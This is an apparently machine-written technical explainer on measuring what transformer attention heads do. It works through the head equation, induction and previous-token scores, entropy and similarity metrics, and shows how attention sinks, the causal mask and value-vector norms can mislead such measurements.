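# Measuring how attention heads route content, and when similarity metrics mislead

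## What an attention head does and what can be measured about it

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector of numbers for each token's position, revises those vectors layer by layer, and uses the final vector at the last position to predict the next token. Most of its parts work on one position at a time. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes attention heads as the only modules that move information across positions.

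Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, measure that movement, often to choose a few heads out of hundreds to study closely. They use phrases such as "a head looks at a name" and "a later head reads the result" as shorthand for matrix multiplications.

### From the residual stream to the head equation

The vector at a position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the description of it that most head metrics rely on. The stream starts as the token's embedding (in GPT-2, a vector for the token plus a vector for its position). Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream, computes an output from it, and adds that output back to the stream. At any depth, the vector is therefore the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added at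 that position. Its individual coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Metrics therefore tend to work with directions and subspaces.

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is the usual test case. It has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. Its residual stream has dimension d = 768, and each head has an internal dimension of 64.

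A head has four weight matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V each turn 768 numbers into 64, and W_O turns 64 back into 768. The head computes its output at destination position i as follows.

1. It multiplies x_i, the residual stream at the destination, by W_Q to get a query. It multiplies x_j, the stream at each source position j, by W_K to get a key.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by the square root of the head dimension, which is 8 in GPT-2 small. The result is one score per source. The division keeps gradients from vanishing in the softmax during training, according to Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*.
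3. The causal mask removes every source later than i, so that the model cannot read ahead.
4. The softmax exponentiates the remaining scores and divides each by their sum. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and then weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
5. It multiplies each x_j by W_V to get a value, averages the values using the weights, multiplies the average by W_O, and adds the result to the stream at i.

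The weights from step 4 make up the attention pattern A, where A_ij is how much destination i takes from source j. Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of Attention*, list its fixed properties: no entry is negative, each row sums to 1, and entries for later sources are 0. Because each row sums to 1, a head must assign its full weight even when the text contains nothing for it to retrieve, and that weight often goes to the first token.

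Step 5 contains the head equation. W_O is linear, so it can move inside the sum:

output_i = W_O (Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j) = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V

Substituting the query and the key into the score gives the other half:

score_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / 8 = x_i^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_j / 8

The four matrices act only in two pairs. The QK matrix, W_Q^T W_K, determines where the head takes content from, and the OV matrix determines what it carries once it attends to a source. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which they run the model once to record all attention patterns, then run it again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, every head is a linear function of the residual stream, and the QK matrices have no further effect on the result.

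A toy example shows why both halves matter. Let d = 2, and let the OV matrix copy a vector's first coordinate into the second and discard the rest. Positions 1, 2 and 3 hold the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and destination 3 attends to them with the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 from above. Position 1 contributes (0, 0.67). Position 2 receives about a quarter of the attention but contributes nothing, because its first coordinate is 0. Position 3 contributes (0, 0.09) to itself, so the head writes (0, 0.76) in total. Only 0.67 of this is routing in the strict sense of movement to a different position.

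In real models some details complicate the equation.

- **Layer normalization.** The model rescales the stream before each head reads it. Elhage and colleagues fold most of this step into the weights, but one scale factor still varies from position to position.
- **Rotary position encoding.** Many newer models use this scheme, which changes the query and key transformations with position. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, point out that the scores then depend on positional information that the residual stream does not contain. No single QK matrix describes such a head in full.
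- **Transposes.** *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) keeps the form W_Q^T W_K, while Wang and colleagues write W_Q W_K^T because they store the matrices the other way round. The dangerous slip is to transpose the finished product. The shape stays 768 × 768, no error appears, and query and key have changed places.

### Seven questions about a head

People who ask how strongly a head "routes" may have any of several questions in mind, and each calls for different data.

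| Question | What one measures | What one needs |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the head look? | The attention pattern | Running text |
| How much does it deliver? | The size of A_ij W_OV x_j | Running text |
| By what rule does it select sources? | The QK matrix | Weights, then text to check that the rule operates |
| Which later heads read its output? | The match between its OV matrix and a later head's QK or OV matrix, as in the Composition Score | Weights |
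| Does it duplicate another head? | Two heads' patterns, matrices or outputs | Weights or text, depending on the sense of "duplicate" |
| Does it relay a given kind of content? | The OV matrix applied to a direction that stands for that content | Weights, plus a direction that usually comes from text |
| Does any of this affect the model's output? | The change in prediction after an intervention | Running text |

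Measuring one property of an attention head rarely settles another. Elhage and colleagues describe heads that attend to a default token when no other token matches. That token gets high attention, but its value vector is small, so little content moves. A large attention weight also doesn't establish that a head affects the prediction. Kadem and Zheng review experiments in which researchers changed attention patterns drastically and got the same predictions. They also cite work on ablation (removing a head's output to see what changes) in which heads with high weights on adjacent tokens were among the least important.

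Measurements based on a head's weights do not depend on a choice of sentences. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) argue for weight-based comparison for this reason in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. The drawback is that these measurements describe what a head could do with any input, including inputs that never occur.

"Routing strength" has no agreed definition, and recent papers use "routing" for quite different quantities. Viganò and colleagues use the attention pattern to measure how much of the variation between positions remains after one attention step. Jamil and Kapadia (2026), in *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, use the scores before the softmax. If the score from token i to token j is 3 and the score from j to i is 1, they call the average, 2, filtering, and half the difference, 1, routing. Their ratio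 compares the two across the whole score matrix and does not include the value vectors. In a causal model, the mask discards one of the two scores in each such pair, which makes the ratio hard to interpret as a measure of what content moves.

Other papers define the word in terms of a specific task. One routing metric in *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) is which answer option's tokens receive the most attention. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) measures the share of attention that falls outside the two relevant clauses.

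These choices change how heads are rated. Viganò and colleagues compared metrics on four heads picked for illustration. A score for attention to the previous token detected a head that shifts content by one position but missed a head that copies from elsewhere. Several other scores rated a head with a strong sink and real routing about the same as a head that was only a sink. Their own score did best, as expected with hand-picked cases, but the other scores still disagreed with one another, so a reported "routing strength" is almost impossible to interpret without its formula.

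### The mathematical tools

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. It is 1 for (3, 4) and (30, 40), which point in the same direction, and 0 for perpendicular vectors.

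The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of a matrix. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so a 2 × 2 matrix with 4 and 3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has norm 5.

Singular values break that size down by direction. Every matrix maps some set of perpendicular input directions onto perpendicular output directions, and the singular values are the stretching factors. In the example they are 4 and 3, and their squares add up to the squared norm, 25. If they were 10 and 1 instead, the norm would be about 10.05, and the first direction would supply 100 of the 101 units of squared size. A score built on this norm would barely change with what happens in the second direction, which is how a few large weights come to dominate a comparison. A head's QK and OV matrices each have 768 singular values, but at most 64 are above zero, because each matrix passes its input through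 an intermediate vector of 64 numbers.

Jamil and Kapadia estimate how many independent patterns a matrix holds by dividing the sum of its singular values by the largest. This gives 1.75 for singular values of 4 and 3, and 1.1 for 10 and 1. They computed this "effective rank" for the directional part of the scores in 1,776 heads across five models, once from the weights alone and once on text. The values from the weights were 2 to 7 times larger than those from text. The text sample was only six sequences, so the exact factor may not hold, but the result suggests that weights alone can overstate how many patterns a head uses in practice.

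A subspace is the set of all vectors you can get by scaling and adding a few given ones. Ignoring biases, each head in GPT-2 small writes only into the 64-dimensional subspace spanned by the columns of its W_O. Principal angles compare two subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other, and each later angle is found the same way among directions perpendicular to those already used. Yamagiwa and colleagues give a toy example with perpendicular unit vectors b1 to b4. If one subspace is spanned by b1, b2 and b3 and the other by b2, b3 and b4, the cosines of the principal angles are 1, 1 and 0. Their squares sum to 2, the number of shared dimensions.

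These numbers mean little without a chance level, the value that suitably random objects would produce. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a cosine of typical size 1/√768, or 0.036, so a cosine of 0.2 between two such vectors is large. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces have squared cosines that sum to 64²/768, or 5.3, on average, so an overlap of "five dimensions" between two heads is no more than chance and not worth reporting. Which random objects are suitable depends on what is being compared. Attention weights are never negative, so the cosine of two attention patterns cannot fall below 0, and two heads that both spread their attention evenly score 1 even if they have nothing else in common.

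### Heads with known jobs

Researchers need to test a metric on heads whose function they already know. The simplest such head is the previous-token head, which attends from each position to the one before it.

Induction heads continue repeated sequences. When a text contains [A][B] and later [A] again, an induction head at the second [A] attends to [B] and raises the probability that [B] comes next. Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in a two-layer model. In the text "Aunt Sally … Aunt", a previous-token head at "Sally" writes into the residual stream that the preceding token was "Aunt". An induction head in a later layer computes its keys from the residual stream, so its key at "Sally" includes this information. The query at the second "Aunt" matches that key, and the OV matrix copies "Sally" to the second "Aunt" position. This is an example of composition, in which a later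 head uses an earlier head's output. Here the later head uses it in its keys, but composition can also occur through queries or values.

Kamath and colleagues traced this example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Its matching rule was looser than the one in the toy account. The relevant heads combined a match for any name with a match for names of aunts and uncles. When they removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic aunt names instead.

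Repeated random tokens make previous-token, induction and duplicate-token heads easy to find. Wang and colleagues fed GPT-2 small 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again. A head's previous-token score is its average attention from each position i to i−1. The other two scores use only the second half, where the earlier copy of the token at i is at i−100. The duplicate-token score is the average attention to that copy, and the induction score is the average attention to the token after it, at i−99.

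The richest set of known answers about what heads do comes from the indirect object identification (IOI) task, which Wang and colleagues introduced. The model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It can do this by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. They identified 26 heads in seven classes that perform most of this computation in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues write 9.6 for head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero (other papers write L9H6).

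| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark the token after the first "John" as preceded by "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal through the induction mechanism |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the last position and steer name movers away from "John" |
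| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" from the last position and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and push against them |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over part of the work when the name movers are missing |

The evidence for the labels is causal. Wang and colleagues replaced a head's contribution along one path with its value on a sentence with other names, then measured the change in the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for "Mary" and "John". That gap averages 3.56 in the intact model, and 87% of it remained when they replaced the output of every head outside the list with that head's average output.

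The list is still imperfect. A targeted search found sets of heads whose removal affected the 26-head circuit and the full model very differently, by as much as 3.09 of the 3.56. Head 0.10 did not behave like a duplicate-token head on the random-token test, and Yamagiwa and colleagues replaced it with head 0.5. They also extended the previous-token and induction labels to other high-scoring heads. A metric that picks out an unlabelled head is therefore not necessarily wrong. Recovering the labels tests a metric on only 15 sentence templates in one small model.

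Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy on it for GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues found that the model ranked the right name above the other in 99.3% of sentences, but they compared only those two names, so the figures need not conflict.

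## Measuring where a head looks from its attention pattern

A researcher can record every head's attention pattern in one run of the model. For a 50-token text, the causal mask leaves 1,275 entries in each pattern, so most studies reduce the patterns to one number per head or per pair of heads.

### Average attention by offset

A head's score for offset k is the average of the entries A_ij with j = i − k, taken over every row that has one. Offset 1 gives the previous-token score. Wang and colleagues compute it on random tokens, while *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2022) uses text from the model's training distribution.

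The chance level for the previous-token score depends on the length of the text. A head with uniform attention gives a weight of 1/i to each of the i sources that destination i can attend to, so its previous-token score is the average of 1/2, 1/3 and so on up to 1/n. This average is 0.32 for 5 tokens, 0.07 for 50 and 0.01 for 500. A score of 0.3 is therefore about chance on a five-token prompt but well above chance on a long one.

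Some papers add up the attention at each offset instead of averaging it. *SlimKV* (2026), a paper on compressing stored keys and values, normalises the sums into a "lag profile", the share of total attention that goes k positions back. Short offsets occur in more rows than long ones, so the profile gives more weight to nearby tokens even when the head doesn't. On 50 tokens, uniform attention puts 9% of its total at offset 0 and 0.4% at offset 40.

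*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) sorts the attention of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B into categories, using 100 stretches of 2,048 tokens from novels. About 60% of the attention went to attention sinks. Of the rest, 8% went to the previous token, 18% to tokens two to eight back, and 36% to tokens at least 65 back that fitted no more specific category. The paper classes 1,005 of the heads as "diffuse", meaning that no single category dominates. A head that attends to only a few tokens can therefore be classed as diffuse if those tokens fall into different categories. When the categories were merged into four families, 191 heads were almost purely local.

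### Induction scores

Olsson and colleagues draw 25 random tokens, repeat them four times and put a start token in front. They score a head by its average attention, over ten such sequences, from each token to the positions where an induction head should look. Using random tokens rules out the simpler explanation that the head attends to words that would plausibly come next, whether or not they followed the current token before.

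The choice of target and the number of repeats both affect the score. The printed definition gives the target as the token that *preceded* the earlier copy of the current one, which is i−26 for the latest repeat. An induction head attends to the token *after* that copy, at i−24, and Tom Lieberum's replication, printed with the paper, uses this target. Code that follows the printed wording measures attention two positions too early. The number of repeats affects the maximum score. In the fourth repeat, each token has three correct targets, but a head's attention to them can sum to at most 1, so an average over all target entries cannot exceed about 0.5 even for a perfect head. With a single repeat, as in the test by Wang and colleagues, the maximum is 1. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) scales its score so that a perfect head gets 1. An induction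 score of 0.45 may therefore be nearly perfect or mediocre, depending on the maximum.

Scores can also depend on the start token. Olsson and colleagues note that without it, some heads that matched prefixes on real text scored anomalously low on the random sequences. Those heads may have lost their usual attention sink.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a tool from Anthropic for browsing attention heads, computes the induction score on ordinary text instead. The score is a head's average attention over all pairs of positions where literal induction would apply, meaning that the source comes right after an earlier copy of the destination's token. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, this picks out early-layer heads that copy literally, but it doesn't track looser matching, which is more common in the middle layers. For example, one middle-layer head matches the vowel sound at the end of a line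 of verse, attending from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". This pair doesn't count towards the score because "gleam" doesn't appear earlier in the text.

Ordinary text also needs a different baseline, because repeated words often appear close together and a head that only attends to nearby tokens gets some induction score by accident. Oskin corrects for this with "lift", the attention to a target divided by the head's average attention at the same distance. Across Mistral-7B, a target that follows a one-token match has a lift of 1.7, and one that follows a two-token match has a lift of 3.8. For head 18.0, the lifts are 21 and 176. Literal induction targets receive under 2% of the model's non-sink attention, so a plain average over heads would have made induction look negligible.

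A finer baseline takes the words into account. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) averages how much attention one vocabulary item gives another across a corpus. What a head does beyond that average depends on the particular context. Early in the training of three Pythia models, replacing every head with its average left the loss unchanged, but this stopped working around the time induction appeared. The paper's measure of deviation uses the head's output, so it mixes unusual attention with unusual content.

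None of these scores establishes that a head does only one thing. Luger and colleagues examined a head known for estimating line width and found that, on general text, it also joined the pieces of long words and the two tokens of a year such as 1776. Among years, it attended strongly only for those from 1000 to 1986. The tokens themselves don't always explain the pattern either. Another head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had written information about Zambia at that "a", and when the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

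### Entropy

Entropy measures how widely a row spreads its attention, wherever that attention goes:

H_i = −Σ_j A_ij ln A_ij

The entropy of an attention row is 0 when one source gets all the attention and ln i when all i sources get equal shares. Its exponential is the effective number of sources. For example, the row (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2) has an entropy of 1.366 against a maximum of 1.386, which corresponds to 3.9 effective sources out of 4. Because the maximum increases with position in the text, one should divide each row's entropy by ln i before averaging, and leave out the first row, which has only one source.

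A sink distorts the result. Suppose the first position is a sink with 0.9 of the attention. If one other token gets the remaining 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. If three others share it equally, the entropy is 0.43. The two heads treat content in opposite ways, yet both look sharply focused. With a share s on the sink, the total splits exactly into two parts:

H = [−s ln s − (1−s) ln(1−s)] + (1−s) × (entropy of the rest, rescaled to sum to 1)

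At s = 0.9, the content part of the entropy is multiplied by 0.1. *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?* (Papamichalis, 2026) measures the two parts separately in models during training. Growth of the sink accounted for 30% of the fall in entropy in a model with 70 million parameters, 95% at 1 billion and 79% at 1.4 billion, although researchers often read such a fall as attention becoming more selective.

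### How unlike patterns come out alike

To compare two heads, run both on the same text and treat their patterns as vectors or as probability distributions. Cosine similarity is the usual choice for vectors. Pearson correlation is the cosine after subtracting each vector's mean. For distributions p and q, the Jensen–Shannon divergence takes their midpoint m = (p + q)/2 and computes

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

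It is 0 for identical rows and ln 2 (about 0.69) for rows with no source in common. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (Wu, Belinkov and colleagues, 2020) used the last two measures and a matrix norm to find each head's closest counterpart in another layer.

Here are two pairs of rows that these measures handle badly.

| Measure | (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3) | (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0, 0.1) |
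|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Pearson correlation | −1 | 0.98 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Cosine without the first position | 0.93 | 0 |

Each head in the first pair gives more weight to the positions where the other gives less. Their cosine is still high because both rows are close to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). This shared background adds 0.25 to the dot product, while the opposite deviations from it subtract only 0.01. The background dominates more as attention becomes more diffuse. Subtracting it leaves only the deviations, which have a correlation of −1.

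In the second pair, the shared sink at the first position contributes 0.81 to the dot product and the other positions contribute nothing. Subtracting the mean barely lowers the cosine. Dropping the first position and rescaling the rest gives (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with a cosine of 0. Cosine and Jensen–Shannon divergence also differ on which pair is more alike.

Sinks are common enough for this to matter in practice. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that 98% of heads in LLaMA and other models put their largest attention weight on the first token. If two heads each put a share s of their attention on the same sink and the rest on one other token, different for each head, the cosine similarity of their attention rows is s²/(s² + (1−s)²). That is 0.5 for s = 0.5, 0.69 for s = 0.6 and 0.99 for s = 0.9. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the rows shrinks to (1−s)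 times its value without the sink.

Papamichalis compared heads in ten models from five families, asking which of two heads was more similar to a third, with and without the sink. The answer changed in between 17% and 47% of comparisons. The main structure in a standard clustering of heads in BERT, an older bidirectional model, also depended on whether the sink was included. This casts some doubt on earlier maps of heads, such as the one in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), which used Jensen–Shannon divergence and showed heads of the same layer close together.

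The causal mask also makes patterns look more alike. Row 1 is always (1), whatever the head does, and the next few rows have few options. In a short text, these rows make up much of the comparison. For a head with uniform attention and a perfect previous-token head, the cosine of their whole patterns is √(h/n), where n is the number of tokens and h is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. It is 0.68 for 5 tokens, 0.30 for 50 and 0.12 for 500, although neither head has changed its behaviour. Including the masked entries, where both patterns are zero, raises the Pearson correlation further, from 0.23 to 0.27 in the 50-token case. *SlimKV* leaves those entries out.

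The causal mask also affects how to judge a sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) measures the average attention to the first position, skipping the first row. It describes an average of 0.5 on 160 tokens as roughly eighty times an even split, which it takes to be 1/160. But the mask limits early destinations to far fewer than 160 sources, so uniform causal attention would give the first position 0.029 on average. An average of 0.5 is therefore about 17 times chance, which is still a strong sink.

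### Making the comparison fairer

The most useful correction is to drop the sink, rescale each row to sum to 1, and report the similarity with and without these changes. Dropping only the first position may not be enough. Oskin found that in Mistral-7B the first line break has the same residual stream vector as the start token, hundreds of times the typical length. Oskin excludes the first 64 positions, all line breaks and any source with more than 5% of a window's attention, which may also remove real content. If a head puts only 0.001 of its attention on content, rescaling turns that 0.001, which may be noise, into a full row, so such rows should get little or no weight. Heads that attend almost entirely to the start token are often inactive, and *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing them had little effect.

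For diffuse attention, it helps to subtract 1/i from every entry of row i before taking the cosine, or at least to report how similar each head is to uniform causal attention. It also helps to report entropy alongside the similarity, because a cosine of 0.9 is good evidence that two heads attend to the same places when each attends to one or two sources, but hardly any evidence when each attends to forty.

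Researchers can also compare patterns row by row, as *EIT* (2022) does, and average the cosines. This gives every row equal weight. Flattening the whole pattern into one vector lets the sharp rows dominate the result, because a row with all its attention on one source has fifty times the squared length of a row spread evenly over fifty. Row-by-row comparison doesn't remove the forced agreement at the start of the text, so the first few rows should still be excluded.

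Even a clean measurement needs a baseline. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) uses the divergence between two models with the same structure, size and data but slightly different training, and calls a divergence large only if it exceeds this baseline.

### Do retrained models grow the same heads?

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study based on pattern similarity. It examines whether a model retrained from a different random start ends up with the same attention heads. If the heads differ, an explanation that names particular heads may hold for only one training run.

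They trained 26 architectures. Twenty-four had 2, 4 or 8 layers, with 50 training runs each, and two were versions of GPT-2 small, with 5 runs each. To score a head, they flattened its attention pattern on a prompt and computed its cosine similarity with the flattened pattern of every head in the same layer of another run. They averaged each similarity over 100 prompts of 15 to 80 tokens, kept the highest average, and then averaged that over all the other runs. They call the result the head's stability.

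Stability was high in early and late layers and lowest in the middle. In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, it fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Letting a head match a head in any layer of the other model raised the scores slightly but did not change the trend. Unstable heads seemed to matter more for prediction in later layers, though the correlations were small and noisy.

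Diffuse attention or sinks could produce part of the stability curve. A head's best match is the largest of 8, 12 or 16 cosines, depending on the architecture. If all the heads in a layer resemble one another, every head will have a close match in the other run, whether or not the two heads have the same function. Bali and colleagues compared heads within a single model and found them most alike in early and late layers and most distinct in the middle, which is the same shape as the stability curve. They take this to mean that the middle layers hold the most specialised heads, which are also the hardest to reproduce. But a layer full of diffuse heads, or of heads with a strong sink, would also score high on both similarity within a model and stability across runs.

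Three of their other results point the same way:

- Stability fell sharply as they lengthened prompts from 5 to 50 words. They attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but the forced agreement in the first rows would shrink over that range in any case.
- Layers with larger query weights were less stable. In the 8- and 12-layer models the correlations ran from −0.03 to −0.84. Smaller query weights tend to bring a head's scores closer together, which makes its attention more uniform and raises its cosine with other heads.
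- AdamW, a training method that steadily shrinks weights, raised stability in the deeper models and left the quality of predictions nearly unchanged. It may lead training runs to the same heads, or it may just make their attention more diffuse.

The study does not control for any of this. Its method does not remove sinks, and it reports neither entropies nor a uniform baseline. The models' configuration puts a start token before the text by default, which would provide a natural sink, but how much attention that token received is unknown. If it were 60%, as for all sinks together in Mistral-7B, two heads whose other targets are entirely different could reach a cosine of 0.69, about the value reported for layer 5. The finding that the residual stream is more stable than the heads has a related weakness, because it compares the cosine with a different similarity measure that has a different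 chance level.

Middle-layer heads may still vary more between runs. Sinks and diffuse attention can only hide differences between patterns, so an average of 0.70 in layer 5 shows real differences. The contrast with layer 1 is doubtful, because a score of 1.0 there could come from identical specialised heads or from eight nearly uniform ones. Bali and colleagues have published their code and the weights of every run, so anyone can check by dropping the sinks, subtracting uniform attention, and comparing each head's best match with its average match in the same layer.

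## Measuring how much content a head delivers

In the head equation, source j contributes the vector A_ij W_OV x_j to destination i. Most measures of how much content a head delivers start from the length of that vector.

### The norm of one contribution

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed scoring each pair of positions by

‖A_ij W_OV x_j‖ = A_ij ‖W_OV x_j‖

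Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a source whose transformed value, W_OV x_j, has norm 0.1, and a weight of 0.2 to a source whose transformed value has norm 5. The first source contributes a vector of norm 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the second contributes one of norm 0.2 × 5 = 1.0. The first source receives 80% of the attention but accounts for about 7% of the sum of the two norms.

Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the norm of the transformed values typically varied by 22% around its mean, and in the most variable head it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. On the separator token, which draws a lot of attention, attention weight and norm had a rank correlation of −0.69, so large weights tended to fall on short vectors. On ordinary words the correlation was −0.06. Common words had shorter vectors than rare ones, though both got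 about the same amount of attention.

They then tested the norm on a German-to-English translation model. They matched each English word to the German word with the highest attention weight or the largest norm, and compared the matches with human alignments. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using attention weights and 25.0% using norms, while a standard alignment program, fast_align, had 28.4%. But a large norm does not guarantee a useful head. The head with the highest average norm had an error rate of about 25% in four training runs and 77.5% in the fifth.

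Routing in the strict sense excludes the pair where i = j. A measure of routing should also leave out the fixed bias vector b_V that some models, including GPT-2, add to every value, though Kobayashi and colleagues include it in the norm. Because each row of weights sums to 1, this bias adds exactly W_O b_V to the head's output at every position, whatever the text contains, so it carries nothing from the source.

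Another choice is whether to take the norm before or after W_O. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) takes it before, averaging the norm of the head's output over all tokens. This makes the score depend on an arbitrary scale. Doubling W_V and halving W_O would double the score without changing the model's behavior. Taking the norm after W_O avoids this.

### Adding up many sources

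A head with diffuse attention can deliver a lot of content through many small contributions. Suppose it gives 100 sources a weight of 0.01 each, and each transformed value has norm 5. Every pair scores 0.05, so a researcher who ignores pairs below 0.1 would miss the head. The total it delivers depends on whether the contributions point in the same direction.

| Directions of the 100 contributions | Sum of the pair norms | Norm of the summed output |
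|---|---|---|
| All the same | 5 | 5 |
| Average cosine of 0.1 between pairs | 5 | 1.65 |
| Mutually orthogonal | 5 | 0.5 |
| Half of them opposite to the other half | 5 | 0 |

The last column is 0.05 × √(100 + 9,900c), where c is the average cosine between two different contributions. The outputs of a head in GPT-2 small lie in a 64-dimensional subspace, so it can't write 100 mutually orthogonal vectors, but random directions in that subspace also give a total of about 0.5.

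The sum of the pair norms is an upper limit on the norm of the output. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on sink tokens, uses this limit to explain why attention to tokens with short value vectors changes the residual stream very little. A small sum guarantees a small output, but a large sum is compatible with any output norm from zero up to the sum. The norm of the output divided by the sum of the pair norms is therefore worth reporting. This ratio is 1 when all contributions point in the same direction and about 1/√n by chance for n equally weighted, unrelated sources.

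That chance level makes the output norm depend on the length of the text. If a head spreads its attention evenly over unrelated sources of norm 5, its output norm is about 0.5 with 100 sources and 0.25 with 400. Taking the maximum over positions can create the opposite bias, because a longer text has more chances for a high value. *CircuitLens* (2026), which uses head outputs to choose training problems, takes each head's largest output norm in a problem and averages over heads. This score had a correlation of 0.57 with problem length. Subtracting the trend with log length reduced the correlation to 0.01, and the highest-scoring tenth of problems then overlapped with the longest tenth about as much as expected by chance.

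Heads in the same layer can also cancel one another. If one head writes (3, 0) and another writes (−3, 1), the norms of these outputs are 3 and about 3.2, but their sum adds only (0, 1) to the residual stream. To measure how much a whole layer moves from j to i, Kobayashi and colleagues sum the heads' contributions before taking the norm.

### Size relative to the residual stream

A head's output is added to the residual stream, so an output of norm 1 makes a larger relative change to a stream of norm 10 than to one of norm 100. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) measured how much this matters in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. For each position and layer, they divided the norm of everything that arrives from other positions by the sum of that norm and the norm of what comes from the position itself. They repeated the calculation,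 including more of the layer each time.

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Norms of the attention contributions | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| The same, plus the residual stream | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The share from other positions falls from nearly all to less than a fifth, mostly because the existing stream vector is much longer than what attention adds to it. These figures are for a single layer. The vector that a position keeps already includes whatever earlier layers moved there, so a small share per layer can add up to a lot of mixing over the whole model.

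Layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. All contributions at a position share the same divisor, so the division doesn't change their relative sizes, but the learned factors can. For example, factors of 2 and 0.1 turn contributions of (1, 0) and (0, 3) into (2, 0) and (0, 0.3), so the shorter contribution becomes the longer one.

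BERT normalises the residual stream after adding the attention output, whereas GPT-2 normalises it only at the input to the next component. Leaving aside the mean subtraction and the learned factors, that component receives only the stream's direction. An output of norm 1 at right angles to a stream of norm 10 turns it by 5.7 degrees, but the same output turns a stream of norm 100 by only 0.6 degrees. An output that points along the stream only lengthens it, and the normalisation removes that effect.

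For models built like GPT-2, the norm of the part of the output perpendicular to the stream, divided by the stream norm, is therefore a better measure than the full output norm divided by the stream norm. This ratio is hard to interpret at sink positions with a very long stream vector, such as those in Mistral-7B, because it is close to zero there for almost anything a head writes.

### Heads that write a constant

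A head can have a large output norm and still route almost nothing, if it writes nearly the same vector at every position of every text. It then acts like a bias. To detect this, compute the head's mean output μ over many texts and subtract it before taking norms. The average squared norm splits exactly into two parts:

average of ‖output_i‖² = ‖μ‖² + average of ‖output_i − μ‖²

Suppose one head has a mean output of norm 10 and deviations of norm 1, and another has a mean of zero and deviations of norm 3. Their uncorrected root-mean-square scores are 10.05 and 3, so the nearly constant head looks more than three times as strong. After the correction, the scores are 1 and 3.

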